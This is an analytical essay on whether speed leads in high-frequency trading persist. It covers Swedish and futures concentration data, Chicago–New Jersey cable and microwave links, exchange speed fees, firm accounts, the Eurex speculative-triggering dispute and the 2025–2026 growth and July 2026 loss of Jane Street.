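These values make the industry look more concentrated than it was, because the researchers calculated an index for each day and then took the average, which counts daily luck as concentration. Suppose four equally good firms take turns having a good day, when one earns 70 kronor and the others earn 10 each. The index is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52 every day, so the average is also 0.52. Over a month, however, all four firms earn the same amount, and the index of their monthly revenue is 0.25.

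The method also drops firms that lost money. If four of ten firms lose money one day, the index for that day covers only the other six.

Trading volume is a better guide because it can't be negative and a lucky price move affects it less. The concentration index for volume ranged from 0.186 to 0.304, about what three to five equal-sized firms would produce, and drifted down very slightly. Speed rank explains only part of this concentration. If each of 12 firms earned the average for its rank, the concentration index for revenue would be about 0.11.

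The lack of a trend in concentration is more informative than its level, because the same bias affects every year. In 2010 the average of the five fastest firms was more than a millisecond behind the leader, and by 2014 the difference was tiny, yet revenue was just as concentrated. A tiny lead may capture as much revenue as a large one, as the finding about rank implies, or concentration may have depended mostly on other things, such as how much capital each firm committed to Swedish shares. Either way, concentration didn't rise over the five years, though it should have if a lead compounded.

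The 16 firms' combined revenue also didn't grow much. It was about 166,000 kronor a day in early 2010 and 193,000 in late 2014, though it rose to nearly 350,000 in two of the half-years between. Revenue per firm had no trend. Meanwhile, the firms' trading volume tripled and their revenue per krona traded fell by more than half.

### Newcomers

If established firms have a lasting advantage, newcomers should struggle, and in Sweden they did. An established firm earned about 1,430 kronor a day in each share. A newcomer earned 1,900 less than that in its first month and 3,050 less in its second, so on average it lost money in both. By the third month the difference was no longer statistically clear. Newcomers were also slower, by 44 milliseconds in the first month and 135 in the second.

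Newcomers were also more likely to give up, though by less than the paper's text suggests. Their extra chance of leaving is 1.4% a day in the text but about 0.15% in the results table. The table must be right, because the text's figure would mean more than 1,200 exits, and 16 firms in 25 shares can make only about 400. By the table's figures, about 4% of newcomers left in their first month, compared with about 1% of established firms in any month.

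"Newcomer" here means an HFT firm that has just started trading a particular share, even if it is a large company that has traded other Swedish shares for years. The results show that learning to trade a new share takes a couple of months and costs money, which is a much lower barrier than starting an HFT firm.

### The draft that called it "winner-takes-all"

The Swedish paper grew out of a study of S&P 500 futures. That study's 2012 draft, *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders*, emphasised HFT firms' combined profits, which exceeded $23 million from one contract in August 2010. By 2014 the emphasis was on how profits were divided among them. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014) wrote in *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* that the evidence was "consistent with winner-takes-all industry structure". ai-CIO's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), a news report for professional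 investors, put the phrase in its headline with a question mark.

The draft covers 85 HFT "firms" between August 2010 and August 2012, though each is a trading account, and some companies had several. Results varied widely. After adjusting for market risk, the median account made 22% a year and an account at the 90th percentile made 71%. Aggressive accounts, which mostly traded against standing orders, earned an average of $74,000 a day, while passive accounts, which mostly posted those orders, averaged $12,600. In August 2010, about 44% of the aggressive accounts' short-term profit came from other HFT accounts.

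Large differences are compatible with having many winners, so the claim rests more on concentration. The draft calculated a Herfindahl index separately for each type of account, again by averaging daily values:

| Type of account | Number | Share of HFT profit | Index in 2010 | Index in July and August 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 18 | 39% | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Mixed | 39 | 51% | 0.29 | 0.41 |
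| Passive | 28 | 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The index of 0.36 for the aggressive accounts describes only how they divided their 39% of the profit. Multiplying each type's index by the square of its share of profit and adding the results gives a combined index of about 0.13 for 2010 and 0.16 for the summer of 2012, similar to eight equal accounts and then six. These totals are rough, because they combine indices for particular months with profit shares for the whole two years. Daily averaging also pushes them up, while counting one company's accounts separately pushes them down. Even so, both are far below 1, the value if one account earned all the profit.

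Concentration rose among mixed and passive accounts, which offers some support for the idea that leading firms extend their lead. But it stayed flat among the aggressive accounts, where the draft found the strongest link between speed rank and profit. If a speed lead reinforced itself, concentration should have risen among those accounts first.

New aggressive accounts lost money in their first month and were more likely to quit, while new passive accounts did about as well as established ones and were no more likely to leave. The monthly persistence of profit was 0.42 for aggressive accounts, 0.33 for mixed and 0.62 for passive, so the accounts that depended most on speed didn't have the most durable profits. But aggressive accounts' returns relative to the size of their positions had a persistence of 0.81. This suggests that some aggressive traders were consistently better than others,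 while their dollar profits rose and fell with the market. Aggressive accounts together made $2.7 million a day in August 2011, a turbulent month, and lost money in January 2012.

Baron and colleagues' wording became more cautious as they moved from futures to Swedish shares. In the abstract of an intermediate draft of *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, they describe "a concentrated industry", but in that of the 2019 article they claim only "empirical support for many predictions" about competition on relative speed. They say that the two markets produced similar findings, including high concentration and difficulties for newcomers, and that high concentration needn't mean a lack of competition. The milder wording suits the evidence better, since the fastest firm in Sweden took about a fifth of the revenue and several slower firms stayed in business for years.

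### What happens when more firms compete

Brogaard and Garriott examined HFT firms entering and leaving a Canadian market and found, according to Baron and colleagues' summary, that more competition among these firms improved liquidity, so investors could trade more easily and cheaply. This is hard to reconcile with Budish, Cramton and Shim's model, in which investors pay the same amount however many fast firms there are. It also suggests that newcomers can compete with incumbents, because entrants that lost every contest would have had little effect on anyone else.

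Boehmer, Li and Saar divided HFT into three strategies and studied competition within each. They found that more competition went with lower volatility and a shift of trading towards newer exchanges. If firms compete mainly with others that use the same strategy, an industry-wide index could fail to show a dominant firm within one strategy, just as London's totals might not show a firm that always won one kind of race. Breckenfelder also studied how competition between HFT firms affects the quality of the Swedish market. Effects on market quality are only indirect evidence about persistence, because spreads can narrow while the same firm stays ahead.

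The Swedish data end in 2014 and the futures data in 2012, and nobody appears to have published a comparable record of individual firms' speed and revenue since. Nearly all the evidence on how long a speed lead lasts therefore comes from years when the fastest firms were still cutting their response times from tens of microseconds to about ten.

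## Who ended up with the gains from faster technology

The Swedish data show which firms were fast but not what they paid for their speed. One attempt to buy speed is better documented because it involved construction, radio licences and eventually a sale. In August 2010, Spread Networks opened a fibre-optic cable between Chicago, where index futures trade, and the New Jersey data centres where shares trade. Media reports put the cost at about $300 million.

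### A cable that led for a few months

Fibre had joined the two areas since the mid-1980s, but it followed railway lines and was about 300 miles longer than a straight line, as Shkilko and Sokolov (2016) explain in an early draft of *Every cloud has a silver lining*. Spread laid a much straighter cable through the Appalachian Mountains and sold access to trading firms.

Microwave radio is even faster than fiber-optic cable, because radio waves travel faster through air than light does through glass. AT&T built a microwave route between New York and Chicago as early as 1949 to carry telephone calls and television.

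In *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013) measured how much time the new links saved. For 558 trading days, they found each millisecond in which the price of the S&P 500 future changed, then looked for when orders for the matching fund in New Jersey began to respond. They compared the results with the radio licences on file at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

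| Route from Chicago to New Jersey | One-way time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Fastest fibre before August 2010 | 7.25 to 7.95 |
| Spread Networks cable | 6.65 |
| Microwave networks licensed by 2012 | 4.2 to 5.2 |
| Best microwave network they thought practical | 4.03 |
| Light in a straight line | 3.93 |

Spread's cable was the fastest route for only between four and seven months. Shkilko and Sokolov date the first working microwave link to the end of 2010, and Laughlin and colleagues, who call the first microwave route "clandestine", date it to early 2011. Firms that signed up for the cable in 2011 may have been paying for the second-fastest route without knowing it.

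By 2012 at least 15 microwave networks held full licences. The slower ones generally cost more, because each hop from one tower to the next adds both delay and expense. Jefferson Microwave's route had 20 hops and was about 230 microseconds slower than light on a straight path, while Thought Transmissions' route had 81 hops and was about 1,216 microseconds slower. At $250,000 a hop, the networks cost around $5 million and $20 million respectively. Good route planning mattered more than money, and others could learn it. Laughlin and colleagues thought a newcomer could match or beat the best network for $5 million to $8 million, though the airwaves along the route were getting crowded.

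They estimated that the cable and microwave networks would cost more than $500 million to build and run for five years. They valued the trades in that one fund that responded to the futures price at about $500 million over the 28 months they studied. At that rate, five years would bring in a little over $1 billion, about twice the cost of the links. Their valuation assumes that every such trade earned the full value of one step in the futures price. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that a similar trade was worth $75 million a year, or $375 million over five years, which is less than the links cost. Neither comparison includes what the links earned from trades in other shares, or what firms spent on staff and computers.

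In November 2017 Zayo, a network operator, agreed to buy Spread Networks for $127 million, about 42% of the cable's reported cost. Spread still had the fastest fibre route and more than 60 customers, but they used less than a quarter of its 432 fibres, and its revenue was running at $22.8 million a year. Telecom Ramblings' *Spread Networks Gets Bought Out By Zayo* (2017), a trade site's report, said that financial firms paid "top dollar" for the route at first, but that it lost some of its appeal once microwave was faster. Those early payments may have covered much of the investment, so Spread's owners didn't necessarily lose money overall. The cable also remained useful for some purposes, because fibre works in the rain and all 15 microwave networks together could carry only a tiny fraction of the data that fibre can.

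### What happened when it rained

Rain and snow block microwaves. When a storm crosses the route, firms with microwave links switch automatically to fibre and lose a lead of about two milliseconds over everyone else. Shkilko and Sokolov's *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (*Journal of Finance*, 2020) uses these storms as a natural experiment.

The main test covers 2011 and 2012, when only a small group of firms had microwave access because the FCC had limited licences. The researchers matched rainfall at 83 weather stations along the route, measured in 15-minute intervals, to trading in the 100 most active exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, bonds or metals. They focused on intervals when precipitation was more than one standard deviation above average. These made up 10.5% of all intervals and came in spells of about 49 minutes.

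For each trade, Shkilko and Sokolov measured how far the price moved over the next 15 seconds against the trader whose standing offer was taken. A big move means the other side probably knew something first. In their draft, this measure fell by about 7% when heavy rain cut the microwave links, and the spread that investors actually paid also fell. The final version puts the declines at up to 6.7% and 5.2%, respectively. The average spread paid in the funds they studied was 1.9 cents a share, so a 5% saving is about a tenth of a cent per share.

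Trading also declined, presumably because firms with microwave links had fewer stale offers to snipe. The futures market in Chicago showed no such effects, which fits the explanation because nearly all the news travelled from Chicago to New Jersey.

To check whether their results came from bad weather making traders in the two cities gloomy or slow, Shkilko and Sokolov used only storms that hit Ohio while both ends of the route stayed dry. The results were similar. Rain over Colorado, Utah and Wyoming had no effect.

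So the microwave firms' lead cost other traders money, and investors bore part of that cost. But that part was a small share of what investors paid to trade, since about 95% of the spread remained when the microwave links were down.

The exclusive lead lasted about two years. In the winter of 2012–13, one microwave company stopped reserving its network for a few traders and began selling the latest prices from each city to anyone who subscribed. In economic theory, there is a reason to keep such information exclusive, since it is worth more to each buyer when few people have it. The company evidently expected to earn more by selling to more customers. Competitors copied the offer within months, and afterwards rain no longer had a detectable effect on trading costs.

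Shkilko and Sokolov also compared the three months before this change with three months after it. Spreads and volatility fell, while trading volume rose. This comparison is weaker evidence than the storms, because any other change that winter could have contributed.

Bill Harts, writing for the Modern Markets Initiative, a lobby group for high-frequency traders, took the study as support for the industry because wide access to microwave data restored market quality. He was right that the harm came from unequal speed. The study measured what happened when storms took away a few firms' lead over the rest, who were still trading by computer over fibre. It therefore can't be used to judge whether investors were better off before computers arrived.

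### What investors gained from automation

The best-known evidence that fast traders didn't keep all the gains comes from the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automatic quote updates in 2003. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, studied this change and found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large companies. Menkveld's *High Frequency Trading and the New Market Makers* (2013) followed a single high-frequency market maker in Dutch shares. The firm's arrival helped a new, cheaper exchange compete with the established one and coincided with narrower spreads.

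These studies are compatible with the storm results because neither had much to do with cutting a response from seven milliseconds to four. In the first, computers took over work that people had done slowly, and in the second, a new market maker and a new exchange brought competition. Investors seem to have gained a lot from automation and little or nothing from the later speed race between automated firms.

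The effects of faster technology also depend on who buys it. Market makers were the main buyers of Stockholm's faster connection, and trading there became easier. The Chicago microwave links mostly served firms that accepted other traders' offers.

### Exchanges and other suppliers of speed

Some of the money trading firms spend on speed goes into towers and trenches, and some becomes another company's revenue. In the earlier example, where five equal firms compete for a prize of $100 a day, suppose the exchange owns the only fast connection to its matching engine and charges each firm $20 a day for it. The firms break even, just as they would if each had spent $20 on equipment, but the exchange collects the full $100.

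In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2024), Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim argue that exchanges profit mainly from selling speed. Exchanges that list the same shares compete on trading fees because traders can easily send orders elsewhere. But a firm that wants to be first on one exchange has to buy that exchange's colocation and data feeds, which no rival can supply. In their model, competition removes most of the trading fees, while sales of speed give exchanges a share of the trading firms' profits from sniping.

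Exchanges treat speed as a product with several grades. Eurex, the German futures exchange, introduced a cheaper connection that is a few microseconds slower than its fastest one. Celent, a consultancy, puts the price of one Eurex connection for sending orders at €72,000 a year. Marketplace's *Why are the NYSE and private companies fighting* (2019) describes a dispute over two antennas that the New York Stock Exchange was building on the roof of its data centre. Critics said the antennas would send market data two-millionths of a second faster than private firms' antennas could. Because an exchange owns the roof, it can still beat a private network that matches its equipment for hundreds of miles.

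Suppliers of speed can lose their advantage too. Spread owned a unique cable and still had to compete with radio. An exchange is in a much stronger position because it controls how close anyone else can get to its matching engine.

### What the trading firms kept

Estimates from the research firm Tabb Group suggest that trading firms' revenue fell sharply. Laughlin and colleagues quote its figures of $7.2 billion for the US industry in 2009 and $1.8 billion in 2012. CFA Institute's *What Fintech Can Learn from Decline and Reinvention of High-Frequency Trading* (2017) gives Tabb's later figure of $1.1 billion for US market makers in 2016.

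Part of the fall in revenue came from a decline in trading. Laughlin and colleagues put US share volume at about 10 billion shares a day in 2009 and 5 billion or less by late 2012. On these figures, revenue fell from about 0.29 cents per share traded to about 0.14 cents. With both volume and revenue per share roughly halved, total revenue fell to about a quarter of its original level. Competition could explain the drop in revenue per share, and so could calmer markets, which produce fewer and smaller price jumps. Spending on cables can't, because revenue is counted before costs. The revenue boom after 2020 suggests that calm markets contributed a lot to the drop.

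The estimates are also uncertain. Others put 2009 revenue as high as $25 billion. In 2015 just two firms, Virtu and KCG, reported combined trading revenue of $1.9 billion, well above Tabb's total for the whole group a year later. Tabb was probably counting a narrower business than these firms' worldwide trading. During the supposed slump, Virtu's revenue rose from $449 million in 2011 to $758 million in 2015, and the Dutch firm Flow Traders more than tripled its revenue between 2012 and 2015.

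Company accounts offer a more direct test of whether firms spend everything they win on the race. Baron and colleagues collected the public filings of five firms for various years between 2009 and 2015. After the costs they list, the firms had between 27% and 65% of their trading revenue left. GETCO, a Chicago firm that merged with Knight Capital to form KCG, illustrates the range:

| Share of trading revenue | GETCO 2009 | GETCO 2012 | Virtu 2014 | KCG 2014 |
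|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokerage, exchange and clearing fees | 32% | 35% | 34% | 24% |
| Communications and data processing | 5% | 17% | 10% | 12% |
| Equipment, depreciation and amortisation | 4% | 9% | 5% | 10% |
| Interest and other costs | 0% | 1% | 12% | 6% |
| Left over | 60% | 38% | 40% | 48% |

(Rounding means that some columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

Fees to brokers, exchanges and clearing houses (which settle trades) were the largest cost in every column. They are mostly charged per trade and have little to do with speed. Payments for data feeds and fast connections probably fall under communications, along with the cost of private networks, so the accounts don't show how much of the spending on speed went to exchanges.

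The amounts left over are too large to fit the theory that firms spend the entire prize, but they overstate profit because the costs exclude staff pay. This omission is serious because the firms compete for engineers. At Virtu in 2014, the 40% of revenue left over equalled about 54% of shareholders' equity. If pay had taken a quarter of revenue, the remainder would still have been about 20% of equity before tax, a good return for most businesses.

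Baron and colleagues say that fixed costs, such as communications, equipment and administration, make up only 15% to 30% of total costs. The figures in their table fit that range better as a share of revenue. At the three firms that list these items separately, they came to between 21% and 44% of costs. The researchers also saw no clear trend in these costs over time, which is hard to reconcile with GETCO's spending. Between 2009 and 2011, when the cable and the first microwave links were introduced, GETCO's spending on communications, data and equipment rose from about $79 million to $143 million, while its revenue fell by 6%.

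GETCO's history only partly supports the arms-race theory. Between 2009 and 2012, what it had left after costs fell by about $370 million. Extra technology spending accounts for roughly $60 million of that. The rest came from a drop in revenue of nearly $430 million, partly offset by lower trading fees. Revenue fell either because there was less trading profit available or because competitors were taking more of it. Virtu had half of GETCO's revenue in 2011 but overtook it in 2012.

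These five firms aren't typical, since a firm that paid for a network and failed would rarely leave accounts for researchers to find. They also earned money from ordinary market making and, at KCG, from serving customers. If firms differ in skill, a few successful ones can earn high margins even in an arms race. The filings show that not every firm spent all its gains on faster technology, but they can't show how much the industry as a whole kept.

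### A race over nanoseconds

The race for speed can continue even at the physical limit, because firms compete on rank and a lead of a few nanoseconds can decide who is first. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014), a paper on the speed of light and financial regulation, pointed out that the Chicago links were already close to that limit.

Firms responded to the limit in several ways. According to CFA Institute, rising costs led some to share networks, which lowers each partner's costs and removes any lead one partner had over another. Others turned from speed to better prediction. Shkilko and Sokolov note that by 2016 some US traders were moving from microwave links to laser links, which were more expensive and more reliable. Slashdot's *High-Frequency Traders Push Closer To Light Speed With Cutting-Edge Cables* quotes a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* report on hollow-core fibre, a glass cable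 with air-filled channels. Light travels through it in about a third less time than through ordinary fibre. Traders were using it to gain billionths of a second, which can be enough of an advantage over the last stretch to an exchange.

A dispute at Eurex, which arose from a feature of the exchange's network, shows how small the leads have become. According to Deutsche Börse, which owns Eurex, a network switch starts forwarding a message as soon as the first bytes arrive, and those bytes reserve a place in the queue for the rest. Traders therefore had a reason to start sending an order before they knew whether they wanted to trade. They finished the order if the news was favourable and abandoned it otherwise. Eurex calls this speculative triggering and allows it. In July 2020 it gave firms a dummy address for unwanted messages to keep them from clogging the trading system.

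Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* reports that Mosaic Finance, a Paris trading firm, accuses some rivals of streaming millions of malformed fragments a second to the exchange, whose counters didn't register them as messages. When news arrived, a firm could use a fragment already on its way as the start of a real order. The firms allegedly did this with custom or specially configured chips. Mosaic put the gain at 3.2 nanoseconds, in which light travels about a metre.

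Mosaic tried the method itself over ten sessions in April and May 2024 and says its chance of being first in the queue for DAX futures rose from 7% to 28%. If that is right, a metre's lead quadrupled the firm's wins, but the firm still lost nearly three races in four, perhaps because rivals were using the same method. A 28% share is about what each firm would get if three or four equally fast firms divided the wins. These figures come from a short test by one side in a dispute, so they are much weaker evidence than the London message log.

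Mosaic estimates the losses at €75 million a year. It also suspects that Eurex had a financial reason to tolerate the practice, because Celent says the technique requires three times the usual number of connections. Two extra connections cost €144,000 a year, at €72,000 each. If firms bought 50 such pairs, Eurex would collect about €7 million a year, and nearly all of the alleged gain would still go to the trading firms.

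Eurex denies that anyone broke its rules and says its checks found no abuse. In December 2024 a court in Wiesbaden held that Mosaic had no right to force the exchange's supervisor to act, so the court did not rule on whether the allegations were true. Mosaic then complained to the European Securities and Markets Authority.

Eurex later announced that from 20 April 2026 it would count packets instead of frames, which brings more kinds of network traffic under its existing limit of 30,000 a second for each connection. Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports that market participants said this would end the technique. A Eurex spokesman said the exchange was clarifying how it enforced its limits, not prohibiting speculative triggering. If the market participants are right, the new counting method removed a lead that rivals would otherwise have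 had to match with chips and extra connections.

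## Whether trading profits turned into wider dominance, 2009 to 2026

GETCO had a better chance than most firms of turning a lead in speed into wider dominance. Two former floor traders founded it in Chicago in 1999. By 2009 it was one of the biggest high-frequency traders, but its revenue fell by almost half over the next three years. In July 2013 it merged with Knight Capital, which had nearly collapsed after a software failure the year before, to form KCG. Virtu bought KCG in 2017 for about $1.4 billion.

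Knight brought a steady supply of small investors' orders, which brokers sent to it directly and which GETCO couldn't get by being fast. Virtu acquired that business when it bought KCG.

### One losing day in 1,238

In 2014, Virtu disclosed in the prospectus for its planned IPO that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days from 2009 to 2013. A slight advantage can produce such a record if a firm uses it often enough, though many readers took the record as a sign of an overwhelming advantage.

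Suppose a firm makes N independent bets a day, each of which wins or loses a dollar, and wins 51% of them. It expects to make 0.02N dollars a day, and the standard deviation of its daily result is about √N. It has a losing day only when its luck is worse than average by

0.02N / √N = 0.02√N

standard deviations. With 2,500 bets a day, that is one standard deviation, and the firm loses money on about one day in six. With 25,000 bets it is 3.2, and the firm loses on about one day in 1,270. Real trades vary in size and aren't fully independent, so Virtu probably needed more of them or a larger edge.

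Virtu made money almost every day and was still a medium-sized company.

### Revenue since 2009

Later leaders earned far more. The table gives revenue in billions of dollars:

| Firm | 2009 | 2011 | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GETCO, then KCG | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Part of Virtu | | |
| Virtu | – | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.9 | – | 2.3 (to June) |
| Citadel Securities | – | – | – | 9.7 | 12.2 | Over 15 (to September) |
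| Hudson River Trading | – | – | – | – | 12.3 | 11.4 (April to June only) |
| Jane Street | – | – | – | 20.5 | 39.6 | Over 40 (to mid-August) |

The figures up to 2015 come from company filings. The 2024 figures for Virtu and Citadel Securities come from MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes market commentary. The 2025 figures come from the trade publication Hedgeweek, which cites unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Citadel Securities' nine-month total comes from *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報.

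Virtu's recent figures overstate its size relative to the others because they are total revenue. According to Finance Magnates' *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips* (2026), Virtu's market making brought in $1.01 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but only $580 million in adjusted net trading income, a narrower measure.

Jane Street's $40 billion in revenue covers 1 January to mid-August 2026 and already includes a loss of about $15 billion in July. Reuters' *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* (Sen, 2026) gives the period as "year to date", and Bloomberg's *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) gives it as "so far this year". However, *美量化巨头被曝，单月巨亏150亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes the figure as revenue for the past year. The confusion probably began with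 the Financial Times report, which PPC Land (2026) relays with the words "for the year to Friday".

### Whether Jane Street's lead kept growing

Quarterly figures for Jane Street and Citadel Securities give a rough test of compounding. Some of them come from subtracting one reported total from another:

| Quarter | Jane Street ($ billion) | Citadel Securities ($ billion) | Jane Street's multiple |
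|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| April–June 2025 | 10.1 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| July–September 2025 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| October–December 2025 | 15.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| January–March 2026 | 16.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

The multiple fluctuated but was higher at the end than at the start. It probably rose again in the next quarter. To have passed $40 billion by mid-August despite its July loss, Jane Street must have earned about $39 billion in the second quarter and the first half of August combined. Citadel Securities earned $7.3 billion in the second quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*. Jane Street's July loss was larger than Citadel Securities' earnings for all of 2025, though results through June had supported a reasonable case that Jane Street was a runaway leader.

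Other firms were growing quickly too. Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* reports that Hudson River made a net profit of $7.4 billion in the second quarter, on revenue more than four times that of a year earlier. War in Iran and sharp swings in technology shares had made prices volatile, which helps every market maker, so much of the growth in 2026 may not last. Citadel Securities' revenue fell by more than half in the third quarter, to $3.4 billion.

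### What replaced pure speed

Jane Street's revenue in 2025 was eight times the $5 billion a year that Aquilina and colleagues estimated for races in share markets worldwide. Even with a generous allowance for races in futures, bonds and currencies, races would not account for most of that revenue.

Much of the rest comes from holding positions for longer. Sen reported in May 2026 that "medium-frequency" strategies, which hold positions for several minutes to days, had lifted Jane Street's first-quarter results. The firm trades with its own capital, none of it from outside investors, so it can hold a large position until the price moves its way, while a rival with faster cables but less money would have to sell sooner.

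In exchange-traded funds, money and accurate pricing can matter more than microseconds. Suppose a client wants to sell $30 million of a fund that holds hundreds of bonds. A market maker might offer the value of the bonds less 0.05%, a discount of $15,000. To keep that money, it needs a cheap way out of the position. It can exchange the fund's shares for the bonds and sell those, find another buyer for the fund, or bet against something that moves with the fund while it waits. The client chooses the firm that offers the best price, usually the one with the best estimate of what several hundred rarely traded bonds are worth. MEXC puts Jane Street's share of trading in bond funds at 41% in 2024, and its share of US options trading at about 8%.

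Citadel Securities built much of its business on small investors' orders, as Knight had. Brokers send these orders directly to a trading firm, often for a payment, and the firm fills them itself. In the earlier example of a market maker and four snipers, the market maker collected $100 a day from investors at one cent a share and lost $80 to snipers. If a broker sent the market maker the same investors' orders directly, it would have no standing offer for anyone to snipe. It could charge half a cent a share, collect $50, give the broker $20 and keep $30 instead of $20. Its edge would then come from its agreements with brokers and its ability to handle millions of orders.

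Trading firms are also spending heavily on machine learning to predict prices. Hudson River's head of AI, Iain Dunning, said the firm's computing capacity would increase dramatically in 2027. Campbell's *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* describes large deals by Jane Street to rent computing power for AI. Rivals can rent the same chips, so this spending could lead to an arms race over data centres, like the earlier one over microwave towers.

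Speed still matters in these businesses, since a slow firm would lose money on every offer it posted, but it no longer explains which firms are largest. GETCO no longer exists. Virtu has grown several times over since 2011, yet its 2024 revenue was about a seventh of Jane Street's. Hudson River, which began as an automated trading firm in 2002, comes closest to being an early speed leader that stayed near the top. Jane Street took a different route, starting in 2000 with US-listed certificates for foreign shares and then moving into exchange-traded funds, according to *华尔街顶级做市商为何踩中AI投资巨雷？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The regulators' data from London and Stockholm don't name firms, so outsiders can't check how today's leaders ranked for speed ten years ago.

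### The loss of July 2026

Jane Street had record revenue of $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and made a profit of $10.3 billion. The revenue overstates what it earned by trading, because part of it came from a rise in the value of its stakes in AI companies, including the AI developer Anthropic and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

It had also invested in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that Leopold Aschenbrenner started after writing the essay of the same name. The fund borrowed heavily to buy AI-related shares and reported a 439% return for the first half of the year. When those shares fell in July, the fund's banks demanded more collateral, and it had to sell most of its listed shares at a discount. The buyer was Citadel, the hedge fund run by Citadel Securities' founder, Ken Griffin.

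Reuters at first attributed Jane Street's whole loss to this investment, but later accounts gave other causes as well. eFinancialCareers' *What a Jane Street partner said about losing $15bn in July alone* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Jane Street had put $2.5 billion into the fund, saw its stake grow to $10 billion and then lost up to $7 billion of that. The *Journal* attributed the other $8 billion to Jane Street's retreat from its remaining AI-related shares. Bloomberg and Reuters also point to bets on Asian shares. Hedgeweek's *AI sell-off and Situational Awareness exposures sees Jane Street take $15bn July* reports that many of these bets were outside the AI sector and had been among the firm's best trades of the previous quarter. Jane Street normally protects itself with options that pay out when prices drop sharply, but these helped less than usual because prices slid over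 several weeks.

Turner Batty, a Jane Street partner, wrote in an internal note quoted by Doherty and colleagues that the firm's short-term trading "seems more profitable than ever". If he is right, the loss came almost entirely from positions where Jane Street had little or none of its usual advantage, such as a stake in someone else's fund, which it couldn't exit within microseconds of bad news.

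### Why trading profits are hard to compound

A firm with more money than its best strategies can use has a reason to make such investments. Suppose it expects a share to rise by 4 cents, but its own buying raises the average price it pays by 1 cent for every 10,000 shares. It earns $300 on 10,000 shares, $400 on 20,000, $300 on 30,000 and nothing on 40,000. A firm with a hundred times as much capital would still buy 20,000. Traders call this limit a strategy's capacity. In a race for a stale quote, the capacity is the number of shares on offer.

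A firm with $1 billion of capital that earns $500 million a year would have about $58 billion after ten years if it could keep reinvesting at the same 50% return. If its strategies can never earn more than $500 million a year, and it holds the profits in cash, it would have $6 billion. To grow faster, it has to find new strategies or enter new markets, where it competes with firms that already know the business.

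Jane Street has been unusually good at finding new uses for its skills. It expanded from one kind of security into funds, bonds, options and currencies, and its revenue rose by more than 90% in 2025. Capacity limits evidently didn't stop its growth, but they help explain why it moved towards the kinds of bets hedge funds make and took similar losses.

Employees and partners also take money out. In the first quarter of 2026, pay and other costs took 36% of Jane Street's revenue. In the second quarter, costs and taxes took more than half of Citadel Securities' $7.3 billion in revenue, leaving $3.3 billion. Owners can withdraw what is left instead of reinvesting it. But Batty's note mentions a "large year-to-date increase in trading capital", so Jane Street's partners seem to have left much of their profit in the business.

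The largest firms also depend on lenders. Banks give them credit and access to markets, and Jane Street was raising $14.6 billion of debt when it disclosed the July loss. Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks’ trading-firm exposures* reports that after the loss, the US and British central banks asked global banks about their exposure to Jane Street and Citadel Securities. If banks respond by lending less, the firms will have to take smaller positions.

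Outsiders may find it harder to follow Jane Street from here, because private lenders hold its new debt and it no longer has to publish its results. According to eFinancialCareers, citing the *Financial Times*, the deal cost $200 million, plus another $200 million a year in extra interest.

### How large the leaders are

Jane Street has overtaken the biggest banks in trading revenue. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that its 2025 trading revenue was 11% higher than JPMorgan Chase's. Jane Street did this with only 3,500 employees, or about $11 million of revenue per employee. Hudson River's $11.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026 was close to the $12.1 billion that Quartz (2026) reports for JPMorgan's trading business. But trading is only one part of a large bank, and JPMorgan's consumer business brought in another $20.3 billion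 that quarter.

Jane Street has a much smaller share of the market than its press coverage suggests. According to MEXC, the firm accounted for a little over 10% of North American share trading in 2024. It earned 62% of the $64 billion that Jane Street, Hudson River and Citadel Securities made together in 2025. That percentage would be lower if the total included Virtu, Susquehanna and the many other trading firms, and much lower if it also included the banks.

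Jane Street's money has not brought it much visible power outside finance. Its stakes in AI companies give it a share of their gains but no control over them, and India's market regulator was able to bar it from trading for a time in 2025. Jane Street is the best example of a trading firm using profits from one market to succeed in others, but its main advantages were in pricing and capital, so it is a poor example of a small lead in speed producing wider success.

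### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Machine learning could change competition in another way, by letting several firms keep profits they would normally compete away. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (2022), Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo simulated market makers that use Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different prices, tracks the profit from each and increasingly chooses the most profitable one. In theory, two such market makers should undercut each other until neither makes a profit. The programs instead settled on prices above that level, and the excess shrank as more of them took part.

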